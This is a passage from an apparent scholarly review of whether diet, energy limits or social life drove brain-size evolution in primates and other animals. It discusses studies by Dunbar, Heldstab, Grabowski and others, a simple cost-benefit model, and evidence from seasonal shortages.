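Dunbar had objected that DeCasien and colleagues tested constraints with their regression while claiming to test selection. Dunbar and Shultz extend this objection to Powell and colleagues and to Hardie and Cooney. If larger groups select for larger brains, but brains cannot grow without richer food, both group size and diet will correlate with brain size, and it makes little sense to ask which predicts it better.

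Dunbar and Shultz add that living species show only the outcome of past selection. A brain that grew because groups required it now limits how large a group its owner can manage. They therefore think group size should be the outcome in the regression and brain size a predictor. They ran DeCasien and colleagues' data both ways, with these standardised slopes:

| Predictor | Brain size as outcome | Group size as outcome |
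|---|---|---|
| Brain size | – | 1.081 (*p* = 0.001) |
| Body mass | 0.869 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.507 (*p* = 0.097) |
| Share of fruit in diet | 0.096 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.001 (*p* = 0.992) |
| Group size | 0.113 (*p* = 0.001) | – |

Group size is significant in the first regression, whereas DeCasien and colleagues had reported a *p* value of 0.74. Dunbar and Shultz could not reproduce that figure in three attempts, with or without allowing for ancestry. Such disagreements can also come from the measurements. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, compared brain and body sizes for more than 1,000 bird species and found substantial differences between datasets.

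Reversing the regression reveals less than Dunbar and Shultz suggest. In an ordinary regression, the *p* value for the link between two variables is the same whichever of them is the outcome, as long as the other variables stay the same. The table therefore reports the link between brain size and group size twice, but the second appearance is not additional evidence. The new result is that fruit does not predict group size once brain size is held constant. We would expect this if larger groups selected for larger brains, which required fruit, but also if fruit selected for larger brains, which then made larger groups possible.

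Dunbar and Shultz's objection shows that foraging need not have selected for large brains just because diet predicts brain size better than group size does. If food supply sets the limit, brain size will follow diet whatever the brain is for. But Dunbar and Shultz assume that diet is the constraint and group life the selection pressure, and the regressions do not establish this.

Dunbar and Shultz's best independent evidence concerns reproduction. In baboons, macaques, wild horses and other mammals, well-connected females tend to live longer or raise more young. The only comparable evidence Dunbar and Shultz know of for foraging skill is Altmann's study of six baboons. So there is good evidence that social skill benefits individuals, though not that it benefits fruit-eaters more than leaf-eaters. Basava and colleagues studied octopuses, which have large brains but are mostly solitary. This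 does not refute the hypothesis, because Dunbar and Shultz expect brain size to rise with group size only in monkeys, apes and a few other mammals with lasting social bonds.

### Cognition that brings in energy

Heldstab and colleagues start from the energy budget and ask which benefits could support a larger brain. A monkey that remembers where a tree is fruiting recovers some of the energy its memory uses. Remembering allies may keep it safer but need not bring it any food, in which case the energy for the extra brain tissue must come from growth, upkeep or reproduction. Heldstab and colleagues therefore argue that cognition enlarges brains mainly where it improves the animal's energy balance, except when the benefits to survival or reproduction are large enough to outweigh the energy lost.

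If energy limits brain size, social skill should matter most where it affects food or effort, for example where high rank gives access to the best feeding places or a good position in the group saves energy. This could explain why group size predicts brain size in some studies and not in others. Heldstab and colleagues also note that the great apes have the largest brains of any primate family but do not fit the social brain hypothesis.

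Dunbar and Shultz dispute the orangutan example, and the answer depends on how one counts group size. Databases list orangutans as solitary, which puts them far from the line relating group size to neocortex size. If one counts the communities of about 14 animals that know and tolerate each other, orangutans fall on the line. That may be the better count, but a hypothesis is hard to test when a species' group size can be counted as either 1 or 14.

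Safety from predators, the main benefit in Dunbar's account, falls under Heldstab and colleagues' exception. The two positions therefore differ over how much a brain adds to survival compared with what it takes from reproduction. Both count towards an animal's lifetime number of offspring:

$$\text{lifetime offspring} = \sum_x l_x m_x$$

Here *l* is the chance of surviving to age *x* and *m* is the birth rate at that age. Dunbar and Shultz argue that foraging explanations usually treat the birth rate as the limit on lifetime offspring, while social explanations treat survival as the limit. They cite evidence that in large-bodied animals, differences in lifespan matter more than differences in fertility, and that hunger reduces fertility only after an animal has lost about 15 percent of its body mass. If that holds for most primates, a larger brain might reduce births very little in ordinary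 years and matter mainly in bad ones.

Nobody has measured how large a survival benefit must be to qualify for the exception, so for now Heldstab and colleagues' claim can fit almost any social species with a large brain.

### A simple model

A small model makes the disagreement more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any species. Let an animal's fitness be

$$W = D \ln b - p\,b$$

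where *b* is brain mass in grams, *D* is the benefit from cognition, and *p* is the fitness price of feeding one gram of brain. The logarithm means that each added gram helps less than the one before. Fitness is highest where the next gram adds as much as it takes away:

$$\frac{D}{b} - p = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b^* = \frac{D}{p}$$

With *D* at 50 and *p* at 1, the best brain weighs 50 grams, close to a howler's. Doubling *D* or halving *p* gives 100 grams, close to a spider monkey's. Similarly, the 25 percent difference between frugivores and folivores could come from raising *D* by 25 percent, lowering *p* by 20 percent, or smaller changes in both.

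If *D* is zero, fitness is −*pb*, so every added gram of brain lowers fitness, however small *p* is. Easily obtained energy then does not lead to a brain larger than the minimum needed to keep the body running.

So far, the model has counted energy use only as a disadvantage of a larger brain. There may also be a hard cap on brain size, because an animal can supply its brain with only so much energy on its worst days. If that amount is *E* and each gram uses *k*, the brain cannot exceed *E*/*k*. Brain tissue uses about 0.24 kilocalories per gram a day, so an animal that can spare 19.2 kilocalories a day can support 80 grams. The best brain size is then the smaller of *D*/*p* and *E*/*k*.

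| Benefit *D* | Price *p* | Cap (grams) | Best brain (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 | 120 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 1 | 120 | 100 |

When the brain is smaller than the energy limit allows, its size depends on the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain, and raising the limit has no effect. Once the brain reaches the limit, it can grow only if more energy is available on the worst days, even if the benefits increase or the drawbacks shrink. In the last row, the limit has risen so far that it no longer affects brain size.

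In Dunbar's account, *D* comes mostly from group life, and fruit lowers *p* or raises the cap. In the foraging cognition hypothesis, fruit raises *D*. The model also shows that a "constraint" can be either a cap or a higher *p*, two meanings the literature tends not to distinguish. If leaf-eaters are at a cap, living in larger groups should enlarge the brains of fruit-eaters but not those of leaf-eaters. If leaf-eaters merely have a higher *p*, doubling the social benefit should double brain size on either diet.

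### When better foraging supplies the brain

In the feedback position, a brain helps to find the food that supports it. Suppose each gram of brain helps the animal find *r* extra kilocalories a day. The cap then becomes

$$k\,b \le E + r\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \le \frac{E}{k - r}$$

With *r* at 0.06, the loop raises the cap from 80 grams to about 107. The first 80 grams bring in 4.8 kilocalories, which can support another 20 grams. Those 20 grams bring in 1.2 kilocalories, enough for 5 grams more, and the additions keep shrinking until growth stops. If *r* reached 0.24, each gram of brain tissue would bring in all the energy it uses and the cap would disappear, although *r* would probably fall as the brain grew and the animal used up the easiest improvements.

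This also expresses Heldstab and colleagues' claim. A purely social skill has an *r* of zero, so the cap stays at 80 grams however great the benefit. A skill that helps an animal find food raises both the cap and the benefit, but the higher cap matters only if *D*/*p* exceeds 80.

Key, an archaeologist at Cambridge, applies the feedback position to human ancestors in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026). Key points out that the better diet in Aiello and Wheeler's hypothesis itself required "more complex foraging behaviour", which their original paper mentioned only in passing. In Key's version, tools first gave access to meat and better plant foods. The richer diet then supplied energy for a larger brain, which made harder foraging and better tools possible. Food therefore both supplied energy and created a mental demand in each round of this feedback.

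The dates are compatible with such a loop. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Simple Oldowan stone flakes appear from about 2.9 million years ago, and cut marks on bones from Oldowan sites show that the toolmakers butchered animals. According to *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026), sustained brain growth began only about 2 million years ago in the best-dated series of braincases. Hand-axes followed about 1.75 million years ago. If tools improved the diet from the start, the first improvement did not require a larger brain, so the loop could have begun without one. But more than a million years passed between the first tools and sustained brain growth, so simple tools and some meat were evidently not enough to start that growth.

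Dunbar gives a different order, which would put the demand before the extra energy. He dates the upturn in brain size to about 2.5 million years ago, when early *Homo* moved into open country with more predators, and the shift to a meat-rich diet to about 2 million years ago. The earlier butchery makes this order less certain, though a few butchered carcasses do not amount to a meat-rich diet. Key notes that archaeologists still dispute whether reliance on animal food increased overall.

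Key acknowledges that there is little evidence for many of these loops and that it is difficult to tell which side changed first. The loop also makes foraging harder to separate from social life. Making a hand-axe takes long practice, and experiments with modern people show that teaching helps, especially when it uses words. If early humans depended on such tools for food, part of the cognitive demand of foraging came from learning from others.

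A loop with a fixed return stops, as the sum above did, so it cannot by itself explain growth that continued over most of two million years. Ben‐Dor and Barkai argue that continued growth needs a problem that keeps getting bigger because each solution helps to create the next problem. They call this a gradient and propose that it was a decline in the size of prey. In the model, this would require *D* or *r* to keep rising. A rising gradient also has to explain why the braincases show periods of growth separated by periods with little change.

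### Predictions that could separate the readings

The two explanations make different predictions about lean seasons. If energy sets a cap, the worst part of the year should determine it, and species that regularly go short should have smaller brains even if they eat well for the rest of the year. The cognitive buffer hypothesis instead predicts larger brains where food supply varies, because flexible behaviour helps animals survive shortages, so a harsh season would raise *D*. Both effects could operate at once, and a weak overall correlation might then conceal two strong, opposing effects. To separate them, researchers would need to measure both how much the habitat varies and how much the animal's food intake varies.

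A change of diet offers another test. Both readings predict that brains will grow after a move to fruit and shrink after a move to leaves, but they differ in how reliable each change should be. Suppose an animal's *D*/*p* is 60 and its cap is 80, so its brain weighs 60 grams. Raising the cap to 120 leaves the brain at 60 grams, but lowering it to 40 shrinks the brain to 40. A hard limit therefore predicts that poorer food will shrink brains more reliably than richer food enlarges them. This prediction depends on there being a cap, because changes in *p* alone would enlarge brains as reliably as they shrink them. If harder foraging drives growth, a move to fruit should itself enlarge the brain.

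The parts of the brain that grow should also differ. Suppose each region *i* has its own benefit *D<sub>i</sub>*, and the burden of supporting a gram, *p*, is the same everywhere. The best size for each region is then *D<sub>i</sub>*/*p*. In a brain with 10 grams devoted to spatial memory and 40 grams to everything else, halving *p* doubles both, to 20 and 80. Doubling only the benefit of spatial memory gives 20 and 40. Easier access to energy should therefore enlarge all regions in proportion, while an increase in a particular demand should enlarge the regions that meet it. On Dunbar's view those are mainly parts of the neocortex involved in social life, and on Milton's view they should include regions for remembering places. The pattern is less clear in real brains, because regions tend to grow together and one region can serve both social life and foraging.

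Foraging performance is the most direct test of whether fruit selected for intelligence. If fruit did, larger-brained fruit-eaters should take shorter routes between trees, visit fewer empty ones, or gather more food for the same effort. Better performance would not settle the matter, because Dunbar and Shultz expect a brain that grew for social reasons to help with foraging too. It would be more informative to learn that larger-brained species find fruit no more efficiently than smaller-brained ones in the same forest. That result would undermine the foraging cognition hypothesis and any feedback loop that depends on larger brains helping animals find more food.

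## What seasonal food shortage does to brain size

Most wild animals eat better in some months than in others, which helps to separate the energy and cognitive explanations. If energy supply limits brain size, animals that face regular shortages should have smaller brains. The cognitive buffer hypothesis, which John Allman and colleagues put forward in 1993, predicts larger brains, because they allow flexible behaviour that helps animals survive shortages.

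For that to work, there must be something else to eat when the preferred food runs out. Biologists call these substitutes fallback foods, and many are hard to find or open. Flowers reported for redOrbit that capuchin monkeys eat hidden insects all year but eat more of them when ripe fruit is scarce. An animal that learns quickly can switch foods sooner and is more likely to survive until the fruit returns. Larger-brained species should therefore live longer. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* shows that larger-brained bird species do live longer, although a long life could also favour a large brain for other reasons.

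If both effects operate at once, they could cancel out, leaving no correlation between brain size and climate. *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* (2015) reports no correlation between relative brain size and seasonality in primates, based on satellite and climate data for the areas where each species lives. This was true across all primates and within each of three groups: lemurs and their relatives, New World monkeys, and Old World monkeys and apes. Either seasonality has no effect on primate brain size, or it has opposing effects that cancel out.

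### Measuring the habitat and the diet separately

Janneke van Woerden and colleagues at the University of Zurich found a way to look for both effects at once, and used it on lemurs and their relatives (2010), Old World monkeys and apes (2012) and New World monkeys (2014). They used satellite images of vegetation greenness to calculate how much plant growth varied from month to month at each study site, then calculated how much the animals' actual diet varied there. Graber (2017), in *Social and Ecological Aspects of Brain Size Evolution*, describes the method and extends it to other mammals.

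Both measures are coefficients of variation (CV), meaning the standard deviation of the monthly figures divided by their mean. The diet measure follows the richest food that makes up at least a tenth of what the animal eats over the year, which for many monkeys is fruit. Milton's monkeys on Barro Colorado Island can serve as a rough example. Suppose fruit runs short for three months a year, and in those months it drops from 50 percent of the howler's diet to nothing and from 90 to 50 percent of the spider monkey's. The howler's diet then has a CV of 0.58 and the spider monkey's a CV of 0.22. The degree of buffering is the gap between habitat and diet:

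$$\text{buffering} = \text{CV}_{\text{habitat}} - \text{CV}_{\text{diet}}$$

The two monkeys share a forest, so however seasonal it is, the spider monkey's buffering score is 0.36 higher.

Van Woerden and colleagues found signs of both effects. Species with more variable diets had smaller brains for their body size, both among lemurs and among monkeys and apes. Larger-brained monkeys and apes also kept their diets steadier than their habitats would suggest, and larger-brained lemurs did so to a lesser degree.

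The Zurich researchers interpret the link between variable diets and small brains as evidence that energy limits brain size, but the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts the same link. The howler's brain may be small because fruit disappears from its diet every year, or the spider monkey may keep finding fruit because its brain is large.

The buffering scores are more informative. A species can get a high score by having a steady diet, so the analysis has to hold diet variation constant, which leaves a more seasonal habitat as the only source of a higher score. The test is then whether larger-brained species live in more seasonal habitats than smaller-brained species with equally steady diets. If brain size depended only on how steady the food supply was, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. Its presence in monkeys and apes supports cognitive buffering, though their ancestors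 could have had large brains before they moved into seasonal habitats.

The diet measure is also limited because it records each food's share of the diet, not how much energy the animal takes in. A monkey that ate half as much of everything in the dry season would have a diet variation of zero.

### Other mammals

Graber applied the method to 41 non-primate mammals: 29 members of the order that includes bears and badgers, 11 rodents and the wild boar. Graber excluded pure meat-eaters and pure plant-eaters because the amount they eat changes through the year more than the composition of their diet. The table gives the regression slopes for these 41 species alone and with primates added.

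| Relationship | 41 non-primates | 115 mammals, with primates |
|---|---|---|
| Diet variation on habitat variation | 0.070 (*p* = 0.680) | 0.059 (*p* = 0.541) |
| Brain size on diet variation | −0.094 (*p* = 0.031) | −0.087 (*p* = 0.001) |
| Buffering on brain size | 0.190 (*p* = 0.090) | 0.119 (*p* = 0.060) |

Species with more variable diets again had smaller brains. The slope was −0.094 on logarithmic scales, so a species whose diet varied twice as much had a brain about 6 percent smaller. Larger-brained species buffered only slightly better, and this relationship was not significant in either sample. It became significant in the larger sample when Graber excluded hibernators.

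Diet variation did not correlate with habitat variation, which Graber takes as a sign that many species keep their food supply steady in seasonal places. Poor measurements would produce the same result, and Graber concedes that satellite measurements of greenness may be a poor measure of food under snow or of a predator's prey. A steady diet also doesn't have to depend on cleverness. The species in the most seasonal habitats ate more meat, which is often available in winter when fruit and insects are not, and earlier work on carnivores found little evidence that catching prey requires a larger brain.

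### Shortages that cleverness cannot relieve

The effect of limited energy on brain size should be easiest to see when even an animal that searched well could find little extra food. Hibernation is the extreme case because the animal eats little or nothing for months. Heldstab and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains for their size than relatives that stay active. Longer hibernation was also associated with smaller brains in toads and extinct cave bears.

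Hibernators live on stored fat, so the trade-off between brain size and body fat may explain part of this pattern. Cold could also be responsible. *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?* proposes that a brain may lose learned skills during long periods at low temperature. If so, a larger brain would be less useful to a hibernator even if the animal had enough energy to support it, and the small brain would reflect this low benefit as much as limited energy. Evidence on whether hibernation damages memory is mixed.

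Some animals that never hibernate show the same tendency. Heldstab and colleagues list Bornean orangutans among the animals whose brains have become smaller. These orangutans live in forests where many trees fruit together at long intervals, and food is scarce in between. The list also includes dwarf hippos and cave goats that once lived on small islands and could not leave when food ran out. Among marsupials, Weisbecker and colleagues found in 2015 that species in more seasonal habitats had smaller brains. Smaller brains in seasonal habitats are better evidence for an energy limit than the link between brain size and variable diets, because cognitive buffering alone would make brains larger there.

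Frogs show a similar pattern, though the numbers are less certain. Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, collected 171 males of 30 species in the Hengduan Mountains of China. Brains were smaller where temperature varied more through the year, but neither the variability of rainfall nor the length of the dry season was significantly related to brain size. Luo and colleagues suggest that temperature matters because it controls the supply of insects, which can escape dry spells by moving deeper into the leaf litter but cannot escape the cold as easily.

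The reported *p* value for temperature alone is 0.048, but the reported *t* value, −1.91, would ordinarily correspond to about 0.07 in a sample of this size. The relationship was stronger when the model also included rainfall and the dry season (*t* = −3.12). Frogs from places with variable temperatures also had a smaller optic tectum, the region that processes vision, after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. An energy shortage alone should shrink all the regions together, so something else, perhaps a lower risk from predators, may have reduced the need for good eyesight.

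### Birds that stay for the winter

Birds show the opposite pattern. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the braincases of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot. They compared brain size with 15 years of satellite data on plant growth and snow across each species' range. Among the 835 species that stay in one region all year, brains were larger where plant growth varied more, both within and between years, and where snow lay longer. These relationships persisted after the team controlled for diet, length of development and several measures of social life.

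Environmental variation explained only about 4 percent of the variation in relative brain size. It explained far more within some orders, reaching 44 percent in owls, though that figure comes from 21 species. Only 50 of the resident species lived at high latitudes, where winters are hardest.

Grouse, pheasants and their relatives are an exception. Their brains tended to be smaller in more variable places, although with 22 species the trend was not significant. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) show that this exception is part of a broader pattern. They divided the world into six climate zones and compared the brains of 1,280 resident species. In most zones, relative brain size followed a bell curve. In the zone with the coldest and least predictable temperatures, large and small brains were both more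 common than expected by chance, and almost no species fell in between.

The small-brained birds of the far north eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are plentiful all winter but take a large gut to digest. They also have large bodies and produce many young, so their populations recover quickly after a bad year. The large-brained birds eat better food and raise fewer young. Many get through the winter by storing food, searching in groups or switching between ways of foraging. Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is the worst size to have there, because it is too small to solve the problem of finding food in winter but uses too much energy to combine with a big gut and large broods. The cost-benefit model in the previous section has a single best brain size. It would have two only if the benefit rose steeply once the brain passed some threshold.

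Both explanations fit these northern birds, just as both fit the contrast between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters. Conifer needles provide little energy and are easy to find, so a bird that lives on them has less energy to support a large brain and also less need for one.

A further difficulty for the cognitive buffer hypothesis is that it is unclear whether birds evolved large brains before or after settling in cooler regions. Sayol and colleagues reconstructed how birds spread from the tropics, and in the best-fitting model, brain size evolved towards a larger optimum in cooler regions. However, they could not rule out that large brains came first and allowed birds to settle there. Fristoe and Botero cite earlier work that supports this order, in which large brains first evolved in fairly stable climates. In that case, winter would have determined which lineages could stay, but some other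 pressure would have enlarged their brains. Sayol and colleagues argue that a brain that uses so much energy would have shrunk again unless it was still useful.

Migratory birds avoid the winter by leaving. They have smaller brains than residents, and among migrants brain size falls with the distance travelled but does not vary with how seasonal the breeding grounds are. Migrants also have smaller brains than birds that live in the tropics all year and rarely face a hard winter. This suggests that migration shrank brains, either because long flights use so much energy or because migrants have less use for flexible foraging. The difference between migrants and residents is therefore not clear support for cognitive buffering, even though migrants have less need to find food in snow. Heldstab and colleagues report that migratory bats also have smaller brains than sedentary ones.

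### Why the direction differs between groups

How long an animal survives a shortage depends on its reserves and on how fast it uses them up:

$$\text{days survived} = \frac{\text{energy stored as fat}}{\text{daily energy use} - \text{daily energy intake}}$$

A hypothetical animal with 1,000 kilocalories of fat and a daily shortfall of 10 kilocalories would last 100 days. A larger brain that used one more kilocalorie a day would cut this to 91 days if there were no food to find. If the same brain helped the animal find an extra 2 kilocalories a day, the shortfall would drop to 9 and the animal would last 111 days. In a 95-day winter, the larger brain would therefore be fatal if there were no fallback food, but harmless or better if there were some.

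How severe a food shortage is matters less for brain size than whether an animal can do anything to get food. An insect-eating frog in a cold mountain winter has almost nothing to look for, while a jay can return to food it has hidden. Frogs also benefit more from a smaller brain, because the brain uses a larger share of a cold-blooded animal's energy.

Several lemurs live on stored fat during shortages instead of searching for food, and some hibernate. This may be why cognitive buffering is so weak in lemurs. Graber's data on other mammals fit this explanation, because the link between brain size and buffering was stronger when hibernators were excluded.

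Lifespan probably matters as well. The typical monkey or ape in the Zurich samples first breeds at about five years old, compared with under three years for lemurs and one year for the other mammals. Graber argues that many small mammals die too soon for a large brain to be worth growing.

Some animals can also move when food is short. Frogs have small ranges and particular habitats, and the island goats could not leave their island, but even birds that do not migrate can fly from one patch of food to the next. Graber suggests that this mobility is why birds show buffering so much more clearly than mammals do, and proposes testing the idea on tropical bats, which should resemble birds if flight explains the difference.

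Evidence from breeding gives less support to cognitive buffering in primates. If clever foraging kept the energy supply steady, females should be able to give birth at any time of year. *The evolution of non-seasonal breeding in primates* compared 132 wild populations of 94 species and found that foraging innovation did not make breeding less seasonal. Broader diets were associated with more seasonal breeding. The result is not decisive, because breeding was also more seasonal in more productive places, where mothers may time births to take advantage of abundant food.

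Seasonal shortage complicates the idea that fruit simply supplies more energy than leaves, because ripe fruit is a much less steady food than mature leaves. If the weeks when food is scarcest limit brain size, the average energy fruit supplies over a year overstates how large a brain it can support.

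## Whether fruit enlarges brains or leaves shrink them

Mature leaves are available all year, yet the primates that eat them have relatively small brains. Their brains may have shrunk, or they may have stayed about the same size while the brains of fruit-eaters grew. If brains grew after lineages switched to fruit, the difficulty of finding fruit may have favored larger ones. If brains shrank after lineages switched to leaves, the cause seems more likely to be the large, slow gut needed to digest leaves, which uses energy and limits how much an animal can eat in a day.

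Neither inference is safe, because a switch to fruit also provides more energy and a switch to leaves also makes food easier to find. In the cost-benefit model above, a switch to leaves can therefore both lower the benefit *D* and raise the price *p*, each of which makes the brain smaller.

Living species do not even reveal which brain changed. Suppose a fruit-eater has a 75-gram brain and a leaf-eater of the same body size has a 60-gram brain, a difference of 25 percent. At least three histories could lead to this pair:

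| Ancestor's brain | Change in the fruit-eater | Change in the leaf-eater |
|---|---|---|
| 60 grams | 25% larger | None |
| 75 grams | None | 20% smaller |
| 50 grams | 50% larger | 20% larger |

Knowing what the ancestor ate is not enough to show whether brains grew or shrank. If the ancestor ate fruit, the leaf-eater changed its diet, but its brain may not have shrunk. In the last row, the leaf-eater's brain grew, but more slowly than its fruit-eating relative's.

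### A model in which brains adapt slowly

Grabowski and colleagues tried to recover some of this history. They had average brain and body sizes for 183 primate species, based on 3,506 brain measurements and 6,608 body weights. Their main analysis used the 128 species with complete data on diet, social life and activity by day or night.

They object that the usual phylogenetic regression treats adaptation as instantaneous. A lineage that took up leaves one million years ago counts as much as one that took them up 20 million years ago, although the first has had little time to change. Their own model assumes that each way of life has an optimal brain size and that brains evolve towards it gradually:

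$$dy = -\alpha\,(y - \theta)\,dt + b\,dx + \sigma\,dB$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of brain volume, *x* is the logarithm of body mass and *dt* is a short time step. The optimum, *θ*, depends on diet, mating system and group size. The first term pulls brain size towards the optimum, more strongly the farther brain size is from it. The second adds the change in brain size that goes with a change in body size, and the third adds random change from everything the model leaves out.

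*α* sets the speed of adaptation. It is easier to grasp as a half-life, ln(2)/*α*, the time a lineage takes to cover half the distance to its optimum on a logarithmic scale. If a lineage with a brain of 100 cubic centimetres switches to a diet with an optimum of 50, its body stays the same size and the half-life is 10 million years, its brain should average about 71 cubic centimetres after 10 million years and 59 after 20 million.

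For primates as a whole, the estimated half-life was about 190 million years, far longer than the 73 million years that the family tree covers. The data were compatible with any value from about 31 million years upwards. If brains adapt that slowly, they are still far from their optima, and the model cannot estimate those optima. It can still estimate a trend for each way of life, meaning how fast brain size tends to rise or fall relative to other ways of life. Grabowski and colleagues warn that these trends are meaningful only as contrasts, because every species in the sample is alive today. A lower trend for leaf-eaters is therefore consistent with every row of the table above.

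### How much leaves lower the trend

The best-fitting model separated specialised leaf-eaters from all other primates, including fruit-eaters, insect-eaters and gum-eaters. Separating fruit-eaters from the rest did not fit as well. This is only weak evidence that leaves matter more than fruit, because the fruit division grouped leaf-eaters with insect-eaters. Together, the leaf division, mating system and group size explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body mass did not explain.

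Isolating the effect of diet requires comparing species with the same mating system. The table gives two such contrasts on the log scale, with their standard errors. The last two columns convert them into brain sizes after 73 million years of eating leaves, relative to the same time eating other foods.

| Mating system | Contrast | Best estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several males and several females mate with one another | −0.67 ± 0.54 | 49% smaller | 82% smaller to 47% larger |
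| One male's range overlaps those of several females | −0.44 ± 0.53 | 36% smaller | 77% smaller to 82% larger |

The best estimates are large reductions, but both intervals include zero. If leaves made no difference, chance would produce a contrast as large as the first about one time in five, and as large as the second about two times in five. Treating the two as independent and averaging them gives −0.55 ± 0.38, which is less than 1.5 standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is greater, because the standard errors are calculated as if the speed of adaptation were known. Among monogamous species, the estimated optimum was higher for leaf-eaters, though again with large errors.

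The model estimated the effect of mating system more precisely. Among species that do not specialise in leaves, moving from the second mating system in the table to the first raised the trend by 1.11 ± 0.27, which would triple brain size over 73 million years. However, this change coincides with one very old event, just after the ancestors of monkeys and apes split from tarsiers, when much else may have changed.

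The evidence that diet affects brain size is stronger within monkeys and apes. In an analysis of 100 species, the trend in brain size was −7.17 ± 3.00 for leaf-eaters in which several males and females mate with one another, against −0.02 ± 0.29 for other species with that mating system. The difference is more than twice its error. Over the group's whole history, the leaf-eaters' trend would shrink a brain to less than a thousandth of its size, but these species have eaten leaves for only a short part of that history. A lineage that ate leaves for a tenth of it would end up with a brain about half its original size. Grabowski and colleagues infer that the brains of these leaf-eaters are still getting smaller compared with those of their relatives.

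In New World monkeys, the group that includes howlers and spider monkeys, brains seem to have adapted much faster, with a half-life of about 1.3 million years. Grabowski and colleagues attribute the howlers' small brains to their shift to leaves. Leaf-eaters in one-male groups did have a far lower optimum than the ancestors, which ate other foods and lived in groups of several males and females, but these groups differed in mating system as well as diet. Leaf-eaters with the ancestral mating system had a slightly higher optimum than the ancestors (−0.79 ± 0.45 against −0.95 ± 0.27). With only 32 species spread over six combinations of diet and mating system, any of these figures could depend on a few species.

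### Diverted energy or lost need

Grabowski and colleagues interpret their results as a decrease in brain size among leaf-eaters more than an increase among fruit-eaters, partly because the ancestors of monkeys and apes probably ate fruit.

One possibility is that leaf-eaters' brains shrank because they evolved large digestive systems, which took energy the brain would otherwise have used. This is the reverse of Aiello and Wheeler's proposal that smaller guts freed energy for larger brains. It faces the same difficulty, since Navarrete dissected 23 primate species and found no sign that larger guts go with smaller brains. A leaf diet could still shrink brains without this trade-off by supplying less energy, for instance to pregnant mothers.

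The second interpretation is that fruit-eaters have kept large brains because they still need them to find food. Lineages that switched to leaves no longer had that need, so selection stopped maintaining large brains and the energy went into digestion instead. The energy explanation also predicts that brains shrink after a switch to leaves, but under this interpretation the cause is lower cognitive demand.

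Powell and colleagues also found that diet became a significant predictor of brain size when they counted as leaf-eaters only species with physical adaptations for digesting leaves. We would expect this result under the first interpretation, in which the gut is responsible, because a monkey that eats many leaves without a specialised gut escapes much of the digestive burden. But a specialised gut also lets an animal live on mature leaves, the easiest food in the forest to find, so the species with the largest digestive burden may also be the ones with the least need to search.

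### What fossils say about growth and shrinkage

Fossils can show whether brains grew or shrank in absolute terms, which comparisons between living species cannot do. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) used data from 37 living and 23 extinct primate species to estimate the brain and body mass of their ancestors. Relative brain size tended to increase across the family tree. It fell on only 3 of 70 branches, mostly because bodies had grown faster than brains. If that is right, outright shrinkage was rare, and most leaf-eaters have small brains because theirs grew more slowly.

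There are now three accounts of how spider monkeys and howlers, the pair that illustrates the debate, came to differ in brain size. Montgomery and colleagues found that relative brain mass rose faster on the branch leading to spider and woolly monkeys, after their ancestors split from those of howlers, than on the branch leading to humans. Grabowski and colleagues infer that brains shrank on the howler's side. Hartwig and colleagues argue from *Protopithecus* that the howler's ancestors had small brains before they ate leaves.

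Reconstructions like these depend heavily on method. For the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, Montgomery and colleagues estimated a brain of 569 grams from living species alone and 426 grams with fossils included. Their preferred model, which also allowed for an upward trend, gave 339 grams. Overestimating an ancestor's brain size makes its descendants' brains seem to have shrunk, so studies of living species alone may exaggerate shrinkage. Including an upward trend has the opposite effect because it lowers the estimates for ancestors, although the fossils did support such a trend. The tree also had only one branch for each living genus, so an increase in brain size followed by a decrease within the same branch would not show. Montgomery and colleagues did not test diet, and they saw no single ecological trait that could explain the decreases they found.

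### The same species with different field data

Powell and colleagues showed that whether diet correlates with brain size can depend on which field data are used. They ran the same phylogenetic regression on two collections of data on primate behaviour and ecology, using the same brain measurements for both. They then repeated it with only the 99 species in both collections. The table gives the *t* values, which indicate a significant effect beyond about ±2.

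| Predictor | Dataset 1, 144 species | Dataset 2, 104 species | Dataset 1, 99 shared species | Dataset 2, 99 shared species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf-eating | −1.7 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| Home range size | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Group size | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

For the same 99 species, eating leaves is associated with smaller brains in one dataset but has no relationship with brain size in the other. The home range results differ less than their significance levels suggest, because all four values are positive and 1.3 is not far from 2.5.

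Many of these variables have no single true value for a species. In one population of yellow baboons, group size ranged from 8 to 44. Across all baboons, estimates of group size vary about 20-fold and estimates of home range about 100-fold. Diet also changes with season and place, so researchers who observe two closely related species with similar habits for only a few months can end up classifying one as a leaf-eater and the other not.

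Home range size was the most consistent predictor, appearing in all seven of the best models for the two full datasets. Powell and colleagues use this as evidence against the view that group life enlarged brains and fruit merely fuelled them, since on that view diet should predict brain size better than home range does. They advise against treating home range as a measure of how hard an animal has to search, because fruit-eating and large ranges tend to occur together and the data cannot fully separate them. An animal with a bigger brain may also need a bigger range to get enough food.

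The assumptions about evolution matter as much as the field data. In lemurs and their relatives, Grabowski and colleagues found no relationship between diet and brain size when they assumed that brain size drifts at random along the family tree. When they allowed brain size to adapt quickly, with a half-life of 4.4 million years, leaf-eating was associated with an optimal brain size 28 percent lower.

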